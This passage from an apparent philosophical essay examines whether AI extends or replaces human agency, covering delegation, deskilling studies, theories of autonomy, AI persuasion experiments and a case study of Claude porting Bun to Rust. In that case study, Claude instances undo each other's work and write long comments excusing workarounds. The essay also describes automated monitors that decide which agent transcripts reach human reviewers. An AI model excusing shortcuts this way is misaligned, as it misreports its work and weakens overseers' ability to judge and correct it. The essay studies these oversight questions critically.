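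Does he deserve less credit now? His intentions haven't changed. Telakivi and colleagues emphasise that the watch removes an obstacle that had turned a duty easy for other people into a heroic feat for him. On that view, his good behaviour is still his own, though no longer heroic. He may also have become easier to blame, since he can now choose to ignore the buzz.

Ilari is a moral agent with or without the watch. Telakivi and colleagues also describe six cases in which whether someone is a moral agent at all in some area of life depends on a device. They take moral agency to require three capacities, and for each capacity they describe one device that supplies it and one that undermines it. The devices are hypothetical, though the technology for many of them exists.

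| Capacity | A device that supplies it | A device that undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Making free choices | Mari has a severe borderline personality disorder, and an "impulse control shirt" helps her to regulate her emotions | Reko's scheduling assistant runs his day until his choices come from the app |
| Deliberating in the light of moral reasons | Riku cannot read other people's emotions, and a helmet detects them for him | Jari's memory enhancer gives him vivid memories of events that never happened |
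| Being motivated and able to act on the result | Lisa is depressed, and a "motivation pump" doses her when she is trying to act | Sari's moral enhancer prompts her to do right, and she stops caring because the prompts don't feel like hers |

Telakivi and colleagues notice that they treat the two columns differently, although both cases consist of a person and a closely linked device. They count Mari's shirt as part of the agent, because without it she would not be a moral agent in this area. But they describe Reko as a moral agent whose app prevents him from exercising his agency, so the app is not part of him. They defend the difference by distinguishing the boundary of a thinking system from the boundary of an agent. In their view, a device belongs to the agent if it contributes to the capacities that make her an agent.

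On this view, if an update made Riku's helmet start misreading faces, the helmet would stop being part of him overnight. That is strange as a claim about what Riku is made of, but it makes sense as a claim about what he is responsible for. The view also implies that a supplier can't show that a product is good for its users by calling it part of them, since we can't tell whether it is part of them until we know what it does to their capacities.

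### Systems that plan for themselves

An AI agent seems to fall outside A[E] by definition, because an extender has no autonomy and an AI agent chooses its own steps. The taxi driver's app also plans when it picks a route, so planning alone can't be what excludes the agent. But the driver makes every turn herself, and if she leaves the car the app achieves nothing. A system that investigates claims keeps writing to employers and requesting bank statements after the officer using it goes home. Because it acts on its plan without coming back to her, the officer and the system look like A+E. Even A+E may credit the system with too much, if Zhang and Varshney are right that an AI cannot share a purpose with anyone.

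Clark and Chalmers allow that other people, who have plenty of autonomy, can hold part of someone's mind. Their examples include a secretary and a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals. A secretary who remembers her employer's appointments plausibly extends his memory, but one who decides whom he should meet is making a decision of her own on his behalf. An AI agent that decides which claimants to investigate resembles the second secretary.

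People could also extend a machine. Clark has held that in extended thinking the human organism "remains the core and currently the most active element". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this remark and then describes the opposite arrangement, with a machine at the centre and people among the resources that extend it. Clark's "currently" leaves open the possibility that the human role will change. When a system reads the file, gathers the evidence and writes the decision, the officer who supplies a missing signature is not the most active element.

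### Midtended cognition

*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) describes a middle ground between what a person intends from within and what a passive tool helps her do. *Midtention* occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of a person's intentional making of something, while she keeps some sense of being its author. The paper introduces the idea with a conversation at a conference. Someone says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but hesitates over how to describe his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses the word to finish the sentence.

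One argument is that the usual conditions for counting a tool as part of its user's mind don't work for AI, because they assume that only the human generates anything. A notebook, for example, doesn't make suggestions. The more directly a passive tool responds to its user, the less she notices it. But a smart racket can also feel like part of a player's arm while it anticipates and alters her strokes. She feels as much in control as she would with an ordinary racket, even though she has less control over her strokes.

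Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also argue that a language model is not a partner like the colleague, because it is not an autonomous agent. They compare it with a system that generates road signs. A stop sign has meaning only because people gave it that meaning, and a machine trained on traffic data could produce sensible new signs without meaning anything by them.

They describe two dimensions along which the human and the system can mix:

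- *Depth* is how finely their contributions interlock. Exchanging whole texts or paragraphs counts as conversation, whereas midtention happens at a finer grain, such as single words inside a sentence that someone is writing.
- *Width* is how much context the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written and read.

With great width, the suggestions fit the person better, but the company that does the fitting may have its own aims, so the result may be less authentic than it seems. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who hesitates over the wine while her AI glasses whisper the name of a bottle. It suits her taste and the fish, but its producer has paid for the recommendation, and two other wines on the list would have suited her equally well. She feels that she chose, which satisfies the definition of midtention, but Barandiaran and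 Pérez-Verdugo accept that this feeling doesn't guarantee authenticity. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* raises a related worry about people whose extended minds contain adverts, and asks whether they should have a say in the design.

### Whose purposes?

Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, takes a broader view and treats AI as an extension of human agency rather than as a tool or a quasi-person. He argues that people write AI's algorithms and supply its data, and that AI always needs autonomous human beings to give it a purpose. He calls this an "extension relation", in which AI helps carry out human purposes and becomes part of everyday life. Unlike A[E], this relation can include an AI agent that investigates claims, as long as people gave it the goal.

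But a human purpose may belong to someone other than the user, such as the wine producer. *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (Noller, 2025) discusses several critics who raise similar objections. Aagaard criticizes a "dogma of harmony" among theorists who assume that people and their devices cooperate, when devices also distract people and erode their skills. Haraldsen argues that many digital systems serve corporate interests that may conflict with their users' interests, whereas older aids such as writing generally served the people who used them. Noller accepts this difference between AI and a notebook, and adds that AI introduces new directions of its own by filtering, ranking and generating content. His account gives a reason to say that AI extends some people's agency, but it doesn't show that the officer at the keyboard is one of those people.

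### The officer and her draft

These theories put officers in the draft arrangement into quite different categories. On Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's scale, an officer who asks for a complete letter and then reads it is having a conversation. If she tests and rewrites the letter, the decision is hers, just as it would be after talking to a colleague, and she can claim it without the extended mind thesis. If she accepts the letter at a glance, the thesis does little to make the decision hers. She trusts the text as Otto trusts his notebook but has done nothing to justify that trust, so it seems more accurate to call her an extension of the machine.

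The harder case is an officer whose software completes her sentences. She types "The claim fails because" and the system offers "the insurance payment exceeds the savings limit". She might have written the same words herself, and she would sincerely give that reason if the widow asked. But with another minute to finish the sentence on her own, she might have thought of the funeral costs, and neither she nor anyone else can easily find out whether she would have.

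An office could make its system more like Otto's notebook by having it draw on rulings the officer has read and approved, and by showing her which ruling each sentence comes from. She would then have reason to trust it quickly, at least on claims those rulings cover.

An officer who says the system is part of her mind also takes responsibility for its mistakes. If it leaves the widow's letter out of the summary, she has overlooked the letter, and blaming the software is no better an excuse than saying she forgot. If she calls the omission the system's mistake instead, she is treating the system as a separate adviser and needs a way to check its advice.

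## Delegation and replacement

An officer who treats her AI system as a separate adviser still decides the claim herself. If she instead leaves the system to work out the decision, she is engaging in *delegation*, which means giving another agent a task with some discretion over how to do it. Delegation can look like replacement because the person who delegates stops doing something herself. Asking whether the machine has taken over a task, a skill or a role helps to tell the two apart.

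A machine replaces a *task* when people no longer need to perform it, as when calculators replaced looking up logarithms in printed tables. It replaces a *skill* when people no longer need the ability behind the task, or no longer get to use it. It replaces a *role* when it no longer matters who holds a position, or whether anyone does. A role combines tasks with the authority to decide and the duty to answer for the decision, so it can survive the loss of many tasks. The officer keeps her role in the calculation case, where she has given up arithmetic, but loses most of it in the sign-off case, even though she keeps her desk, salary and job title.

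Skills rarely disappear as completely as tasks do. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, points out that a doctor who no longer calculates every number by hand must still notice when one is clinically implausible. Yao also describes a stronger claim, *formative obsolescence*, which holds that the practice that once taught people an ability no longer matters because they can get the output without it. But writing essays, for example, was also how students learned what counts as evidence, and they don't learn that by having a machine produce the essay.

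Replacement can happen without delegation. A calculator takes over a task, but nobody delegates to it because it has no discretion. The officer in sign-off delegated nothing herself, but she lost her part in the claims when the minister delegated them to the system. It therefore matters who the *principal* is, meaning the person or body that hands over the task.

### What the principal keeps

People have always done large things by delegating. The owner of three bakeries can't bake all the bread, so she hires managers and bakers. An architect may never lay a brick, or know how to lay one well, but the house is still her work. A general orders a division to take a bridge by nightfall and leaves the route to its commander, who can see the ground. All three benefit from giving their delegates discretion, because the delegates know things they don't. If the general had to specify every step,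 he would gain little by having a commander. Brey's landlord gained in the same way when he hired an expert to work out his rice planting.

These examples assume that the principal sets the aim, can judge the result and can take the task back. Without these conditions, the principal can lose control. A general is no longer in command if the commander under him chooses which war to fight. An architect who can't tell a sound wall from a crooked one can only approve whatever the builder puts up. If the bakery's manager is the only person who knows the recipes and the suppliers, the owner can't dismiss him and may soon have to take orders from him.

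None of this requires the principal to be good at the work. An architect can reject a crooked wall without being able to build a straight one. Taking a task back means ending the arrangement and getting the work done some other way, with consequences the principal can bear. This seldom means doing the work oneself. A general who loses faith in a commander, for example, appoints another.

### Why capable AI might break the arrangement

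Someone who doubts that advanced AI extends its users can grant all this and argue as follows:

1. Delegation extends a principal's agency only if she can judge the result and take the task back.
2. As AI systems become better and faster than people at a task, people lose the ability to judge the results.
3. As people stop performing the task, they lose the ability to take it back.
4. So delegating to sufficiently advanced AI replaces the principal, even if she still sets the aim.

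Requiring the principal to be able to judge the work seems too strict. A patient can't assess her surgeon's technique, yet the operation still serves her ends. Yao answers that the standard applies to institutions as well as individuals. No society can expect everyone to master every operation they depend on, and delegation stays accountable if enough ability remains among the people affected, the professionals who deal with them and the wider public. The patient relies on licensing boards, second opinions and other surgeons. This is a good reply, but it only moves the requirement from the patient to the profession. If no surgeon could assess the work, the patient would have nobody to ask for a second opinion.

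The claim that people lose the ability to judge better work is also open to doubt, because checking is often easier than doing. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can confirm that a completed grid is right. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers. According to the version of the study that OwnYourAI republished, they often gave Claude tasks that were easy to verify, low-stakes or boring. But checking is easy only when somebody can state the standard in advance, as with a sudoku. That may not be possible for a widow's claim that depends on whether funeral costs should count against an insurance payment.

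The more work an AI produces, the harder it is to check, even when the standard is clear. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude generates more code. A second AI system can help with the reviewing, but the principal has then delegated some of the judging too, and she needs a reason to trust the reviewer. She may have one, just as a company director can trust an auditor whose job is narrower than running the company, but it must come from something other than the reviewer's own reports.

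A defender of delegation can answer the claim that people can't take tasks back by saying that organisations know how to preserve skills. Airlines send pilots to simulators to practise emergencies that most of them will never meet. An office could have its officers decide some claims unaided each week, or keep a second supplier ready. Yao doubts that institutions will do this. While acceptable results keep arriving, there is pressure to delegate more, and each success can remove another chance to learn how to oversee the system. The problem appears later, when somebody has to explain or repair a decision and nobody has practised. Yao calls the result *capacity dissolution*, the loss of the practices that let people explain, challenge and repair the work they rely on. It differs from ordinary deskilling because it can happen while a few specialists keep the skill and the results remain excellent.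 Yao's paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how often this happens.

So the argument's conclusion follows for advanced AI only where nobody can check the system's work and nobody can manage without the system. Whether that is the case depends on the job and on how people have organised it.

### The port of Bun

In an unusually well-documented case from May 2026, the software engineer Jarred Sumner delegated the translation of Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript code, to a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5. He had written the first version in a year, without AI, in the programming language Zig. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and Bun suffered from leaks and crashes when they got it wrong. The new version is in Rust, a language that catches many such mistakes before a program runs. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments,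 and the translation took 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical Zig patterns into Rust, and turned the discussion into a written guide. A further round of analysis determined how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. When he started on the rest, the Claude instances began undoing each other's work within about two minutes, so he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. He ran about 50 *workflows*, loops in which some instances write code and others review it. About 64 instances were running at the peak. Each reviewing instance saw only the proposed change, without the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong.

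He specified a mechanical translation that would keep Bun's structure and behaviour, be done all at once, and leave improvements for later. He had also come up with the idea of moving to Rust, and he decided to release nothing until he trusted the result.

He could also judge the result, mostly because Bun's developers had already built a test suite in TypeScript. Neither version of Bun was written in that language, so the same tests could run on both. On one platform, the suite made almost 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. He also read much of the code next to the original, though he can't have read it all closely. The port added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them at one line per second without a break would take longer than the port did.

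His most useful interventions were about the process. A manager who can't read every report can still learn to recognize a bad one. At one point he noticed instances writing suspiciously long comments to excuse workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The instances stopped doing this within a few hours.

Even so, 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then broke) got past the tests and the reviewers. In one of them, the Zig program carried out an instruction while checking a condition. Rust leaves such checks out of the released version, so the instruction disappeared too, although the two pieces of code looked almost identical. Sumner reports that his team has fixed all 19 and that the new version also repairs 128 bugs in the old one.

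Until he merged the new code, Sumner could easily have thrown it away and kept the Zig version. Afterwards his team still had to maintain the result, and he says they can, because anyone who understood the old code will understand a mechanical translation of it. But the team could not have taken back the translation itself. Sumner says they would never have spent a year on it and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. On that account, the AI replaced nobody, since without it there would have been no port.

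The conditions held fairly well, then, but the circumstances were favourable. Few jobs come with a working original to copy and a million checks. Sumner also had years of knowledge from writing the program himself, which an engineer who had only ever supervised AI would lack. He also has a stake in how the port is judged, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model. Willison (2026) did find evidence that his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was running the unreleased version of Bun. This supports Sumner's claim that the port is in daily use, but it doesn't show much about how well anyone understands the code.

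### Counting how much people delegate

Most delegation to AI leaves no such account, so researchers rely on counts. The best-known counts come from Anthropic, which measures the use of its own product.

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) groups five types of conversation under two headings. *Automation* covers directive requests ("translate this document") and feedback loops, in which the user sends the work back with short corrections. *Augmentation* covers working through a task together, asking Claude to check something, and learning. Augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer version, in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025, according to PPC Land.

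Automation is more common among businesses that build Claude into their own software, although Anthropic recorded a sharp fall in their use of it over the same period. PPC Land attributes this to a shift in how workflows are classified, so the fall is weak evidence that businesses took work back from AI.

These categories describe how people talk to Claude, and the transcripts don't show what users do with the answers afterward. A twenty-turn chat counts as augmentation even if the user believes every word, while an officer who types "decide this claim" and then spends an hour checking the reply against the file is counted under automation. Much of Sumner's port would probably count as automation too.

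The product people use also affects the count. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) compares people who use Claude to write a blog post or article. The median conversation in the chat and office products has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. The requests are similar, so how a person is counted may depend on which product she used. The March edition adds that people who signed up at least six months earlier give fewer directives and revise more. Experience may have taught them to stay involved, or early adopters may have differed from later ones from the start.

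In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of its own research. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the company rates its AI research and development on a scale from the research group Epoch AI:

- AL0 means that AI plays no part.
- At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.
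- At AL5, AI would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without anyone's involvement.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. At AL5, the principal would no longer even set the aims, at least for the problem at hand.

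Anthropic produced both measures itself. It built the research index, which it calls a prototype, from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A company that sells AI also has some interest in a high number, although this number came with a warning that people may find increasingly capable systems harder to understand and control.

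The definition of AL4 includes a human supervisor but doesn't specify how much of the work she sees. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. This may be a sensible use of the reviewers' time, and the engineers who set the tasks presumably look at results too, but people's ability to judge the work as a whole depends heavily on whether the monitors pick the right cases.

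### Whether people can take a task back

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used the AI for some examinations and not for others. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648.

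Each of these doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real loss of skill within three months would be alarming. But the researchers couldn't randomise the introduction of the AI, and the centres also became busier. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Detection *with* the AI was 25.3%, also below the old unaided rate, although trials have generally found that such systems help doctors find more. This suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too. The study gives good reason to worry about deskilling and to run a better test, but it can't show how much of the drop the AI caused.

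*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on learning a new skill. In it, 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

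Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who mostly let it write or repair the code scored below 40% on average, while those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored higher may already have been better learners. The experiment was also small, covered a single library and tested people within the hour, so it can't show whether the assisted group would have caught up after a month on the job. Still, the assisted learners did worst at finding errors, which a supervisor of AI-written code has to do.

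Other results suggest that the loss is avoidable. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Those who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the control group once they lost access to it, but a version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Professional Go players even seem to have improved after AI surpassed them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim et al., 2023) compares players' moves over seven decades and finds that their decisions became better and more original once superhuman programs existed. But Go players have to compete without the AI they study with, whereas most offices that buy an AI system never ask their staff to work without it.

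More recent survey evidence appears reassuring. Anthropic's June edition links the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they use it. Of these users, 68% said they were learning more with AI, and those who delegated most said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic concedes that these are self-assessments and don't rule out that users are losing skills. Someone can learn a lot about a new subject while getting worse at an old one, and may not notice until she tries the old one again.

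None of these studies tested whether an organisation could actually take a task back. The Polish doctors could still do colonoscopies unaided, even if they had become worse at them, so screening could continue without AI, though they would miss some growths. Taking a task back becomes harder when people leave and nobody trains successors. If the benefits office dropped its system after a year, officers who remembered how to decide claims could resume, slowly and with more mistakes. After fifteen years it might have no such officers left, and it would have to rebuild the skill from old files or buy another system.

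### The achievement gap

A principal may lose something by delegating work, even if they can judge it and take it back. *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2021) argues that achievement is part of what makes work meaningful and that automation threatens it. Philosophers already use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a machine causes harm and no human seems fairly responsible. An *achievement gap* is the counterpart for good results, where no human can fairly count the result as an achievement.

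On their account, the greatness of an achievement depends on the value of the product, how the person's own abilities contributed to it, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether she did it voluntarily. Automation can raise the value of the product while reducing the human contribution and effort. For example, an officer might once have spent an afternoon finding the one rule that would let a widow keep her payment. If the system now finds it in a second, the widow is better off, but the officer has no reason to be proud of the result.

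An obvious reply is that the achievement now lies in choosing and directing. People don't think less of a conductor for not playing the violin. Sumner wrote almost none of the new code, but he saw that the port was worth trying, designed the process and recognised when it was going wrong. With 11 days of this work, he brought about something he thinks would otherwise never have existed. It would be odd to say that he achieved nothing, though whether he also deserves credit as the port's author is a question for the discussion of works.

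The reply works only while directing remains difficult and the results depend on who does it. *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* contrasts an instrument, such as a piano, which gives results in proportion to the player's skill, with a device, such as central heating, which delivers warmth to anyone who turns the dial. During the port, Claude was closer to a piano. Sumner stresses that he did not just type "Rewrite Bun in Rust. Don't make any mistakes." If a later model needed only that prompt, the software might be even better, but people would have much less to be proud of.

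Directing AI also takes fewer people than doing the work did. Three engineers spending a year on a port would each have shared in the achievement, but the AI version needed only one supervisor for 11 days. In the benefits office, a few people might find satisfaction in designing the system and deciding the cases it can't handle. The officer who approves three hundred of its decisions a day is also supposed to be directing it, but she would have trouble naming anything she achieved.

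## Authorship of one's own aims and life

Brey's landlord wanted rice, and Sumner wanted a Rust version of Bun, before either handed over any work. But people also ask AI systems what they should want. Suppose the refused claimant retrains on the advice of the benefits office's career software, becomes a bookkeeper and comes to like the job. She did all the studying herself, but whether she is the author of her new career depends on what makes an aim a person's own. Philosophers disagree about that, including whether it matters where the aim came from.

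### Part author of a life

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. The word "part" is important. Nobody chooses her parents or her first language, and Raz did not think that an autonomous life has to follow a plan. People can change their minds, or drift for a few years, and still shape their lives through a succession of decisions. He set three conditions:

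- *Adequate options.* Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit with enough food, who can decide only such things as when to eat and when to scratch his ear. He also imagined a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her, so that she can think only of escape. The man has nothing but trivial choices, and the woman has nothing but choices about survival. An autonomous person needs large and small choices, among options that really differ.
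- *Mental abilities.* She must be able to understand her options, make plans and carry them out.
- *Independence.* Nobody may coerce or manipulate her. Coercion takes options away, while manipulation, as Raz understood it, perverts the way she reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals.

The software can help meet these conditions. If the claimant never knew that a fifty-year-old without a degree could become a bookkeeper, the software has given her an option by telling her. But if it shows her thirty jobs that all involve much the same office work, it has added very little to her options. And if the office stops payments to anyone who turns down the top suggestion, she doesn't choose independently, however good the suggestion is.

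Coercion is fairly easy to recognise. Manipulation is harder, because we need some idea of how people form goals properly before we can say that an influence distorts how someone forms hers. Procedural theories are attempts to describe proper goal formation without judging whether the goals themselves are good.

### Desires that people stand behind

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed such a theory in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to act, so when he takes the drug he acts on a desire he disowns. A willing addict has the same craving and is content to act on it. On Frankfurt's view, a desire is someone's own if she endorses it. The bookkeeper easily meets this condition, since she wants to do her job and is glad that she wants to.

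Critics asked why the higher desire should count as what the person herself wants, when it may be just another desire she happened to acquire. If it needs approval from a still higher desire, the approvals never end. Frankfurt answered that they end when a person commits herself decisively, and later that she must be wholehearted, with no unresolved conflict about what she wants. But a skilful manipulator could give her both a desire and wholehearted approval of it. Frankfurt accepted that the desire would still be hers, whatever caused it. On his view, if an AI system changed what people want and made them wholeheartedly approve of the change, their aims would still be their own.

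John Christman found that hard to accept and made a desire's history part of the test. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he argued that a desire is someone's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. She must also be minimally rational and not deceiving herself, and nothing, such as hypnosis, may have disabled her ability to reflect. His later work asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire once she considered how it arose. She doesn't have to approve of the process, only not reject it, which suits ordinary desires such as a love of football, since few people ever approved the way they acquired them.

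Suppose the bookkeeper learns that the software ranked bookkeeping first because a college paid for the placement. She may feel that somebody else has been directing her life, and then the aim fails Christman's test. Or she may be annoyed with the supplier but conclude that the job suits her anyway. In that case the career is hers, although the supplier still wronged her by hiding the payment.

People often give inaccurate accounts of their own choices. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli describes an experiment at Lund University in which participants picked the most attractive of several faces and the researchers then handed them a different one. Most did not notice and went on to explain a choice they had never made. This is a serious problem for any test that relies on introspection alone. Christman's test can handle it better because it depends on how the bookkeeper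 would react to the facts, which someone else can supply. The supplier, for example, can tell her about the college's payment, which she could not discover by searching her memory.

### Teachers and manipulators

Relational theorists think that people become able to choose only through other people, whereas both procedural theories can give the impression that a person first has a self and then lets influences in. Cavalli traces part of the relational criticism to the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who argued that equating autonomy with independence left out care, and to the political theorist Michael Sandel, who denied that anyone exists prior to their social ties. The legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky made the constructive point that parents, teachers and friends enable people to become autonomous.

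Cavalli treats autonomy as a process that depends on a person's surroundings, and places it on a scale from complete determination to self-determination. He quotes the neuroethicist Eric Racine, who observes that the traditional idea of autonomy is abstract, which protects its moral value from awkward empirical findings. Cavalli replies that an idea cut off from how people live is worth little, though he wants to keep the legal protections it produced, such as informed consent. His scale allows for degrees of authorship, which seems right, but he doesn't explain which influences move a person toward either end.

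A good test case is a pupil who comes to love geometry because of her teacher. She didn't ask for this new desire, and the teacher may have used charm, praise and carefully chosen puzzles to produce it. A manipulative tutor might use the same methods to make her crave his approval, so that her parents keep paying him.

| Account | Why the teacher passes | Which manipulator might pass as well |
|---|---|---|
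| Raz | She adds to the pupil's abilities and options and does not distort how she decides | None, but only because the account rules out manipulation without fully defining it |
| Frankfurt | The pupil stands behind her love of geometry | One who also makes her approve of the desire he gave her |
| Christman | The pupil would not object if she saw how the teacher had done it | One who has slowly taught her not to mind such methods |
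| Relational theories | The pupil becomes better able to question people, including the teacher | One who builds up her confidence about everything except his own role |

No account handles every case, but the accounts suggest similar things to look for. A good teacher can usually explain her methods without ruining their effect, and her pupil needs her less over time. The tutor depends on his pupil not understanding his methods and continuing to need him. An office could check whether its career software's recommendations would still persuade claimants after a full explanation of how it ranks jobs, and whether claimants who use it get better at thinking about work.

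### Technologies that shape aims

Mediation theory seems to undermine all these tests. Verbeek, who with Kiran rejected the idea that people and tools are fully formed before they interact, argued in *Moralizing Technology* (2011) that technologies help to shape moral decisions. His best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The image shows the foetus apart from its mother's body, much as if it were a separate person, and the scan can reveal signs of conditions such as Down's syndrome. The foetus becomes a possible patient, and its parents may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Parents who refuse the scan have also made a decision, one their grandparents never faced. The scan helped create the situation in which the parents needed an aim, rather than serving one they already had.

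Even if technology or other people shape all aims, it still makes sense to ask whether AI has taken over a person's aims. Upbringing and language also shape every aim, yet people can still tell a teacher from a con artist. Shaping alone therefore can't be what is wrong with manipulated aims, and the difference must lie in how the shaping happens. Verbeek does not conclude that people's aims are never their own either. He follows the French philosopher Michel Foucault in thinking of freedom as a relation that people work out with the forces that form them, and he thinks they can take a deliberate part in how technology forms them.

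Mediation theory therefore changes the question to which kinds of influence a person could endorse if she understood them. But the standards she uses to judge the software are themselves a product of influence, and if she has consulted an AI system about everything since she was twelve, they may have come partly from that system. She cannot step outside every influence at once, but she can check one against others, such as a friend who has never used the software, a rival system, or her memory of what made her miserable in earlier jobs. These checks stop working when all the influences have the same source, so mediation theory makes it more worrying if someone takes all her advice from a single AI system.

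### Accepted answers and changed attitudes

Evidence that people follow AI does not always show that AI shapes their aims. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested 359 people on seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

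People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. They also felt more confident than the people working alone (77% versus 65%). When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about four times in five. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

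The four-in-five figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. That drop includes the almost half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so the effect on those who did consult it was probably nearly twice as large. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid a small bonus for each correct answer and told people immediately whether they were right. People rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% without the bonus and feedback.

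These results cover only the answers that participants accepted. The participants wanted to solve the puzzles both before and after they used the chat. A claimant who asks what to do with her life has no answer key to check a reply against, and she may wait years for the kind of feedback that helped in the experiment.

Research on persuasion comes closer to people's aims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and prepared in advance for cash prizes. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about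 a neutral subject did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

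In the fourth experiment, people could give away some of a £1 bonus after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think, at least when little is at stake.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, and they detected none on a new donation.

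These experiments show changes in attitudes, but not clearly in aims. Someone who comes to support a policy because she hears that it will save lives may have cared about saving lives all along. Christman's test would still apply to her new attitude. If she learned that the claims that persuaded her were false, she might well reject the way she came to hold it. Learning only that an AI had made the argument might matter less, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

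### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments last minutes, but some people discuss their lives with a chatbot for months. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. They don't count deferring to someone or losing a skill as disempowering in itself. For example, a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still go where she wants.

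Claude models screened and rated the conversations so the researchers did not have to read private chats. The models mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone's values are. Their ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

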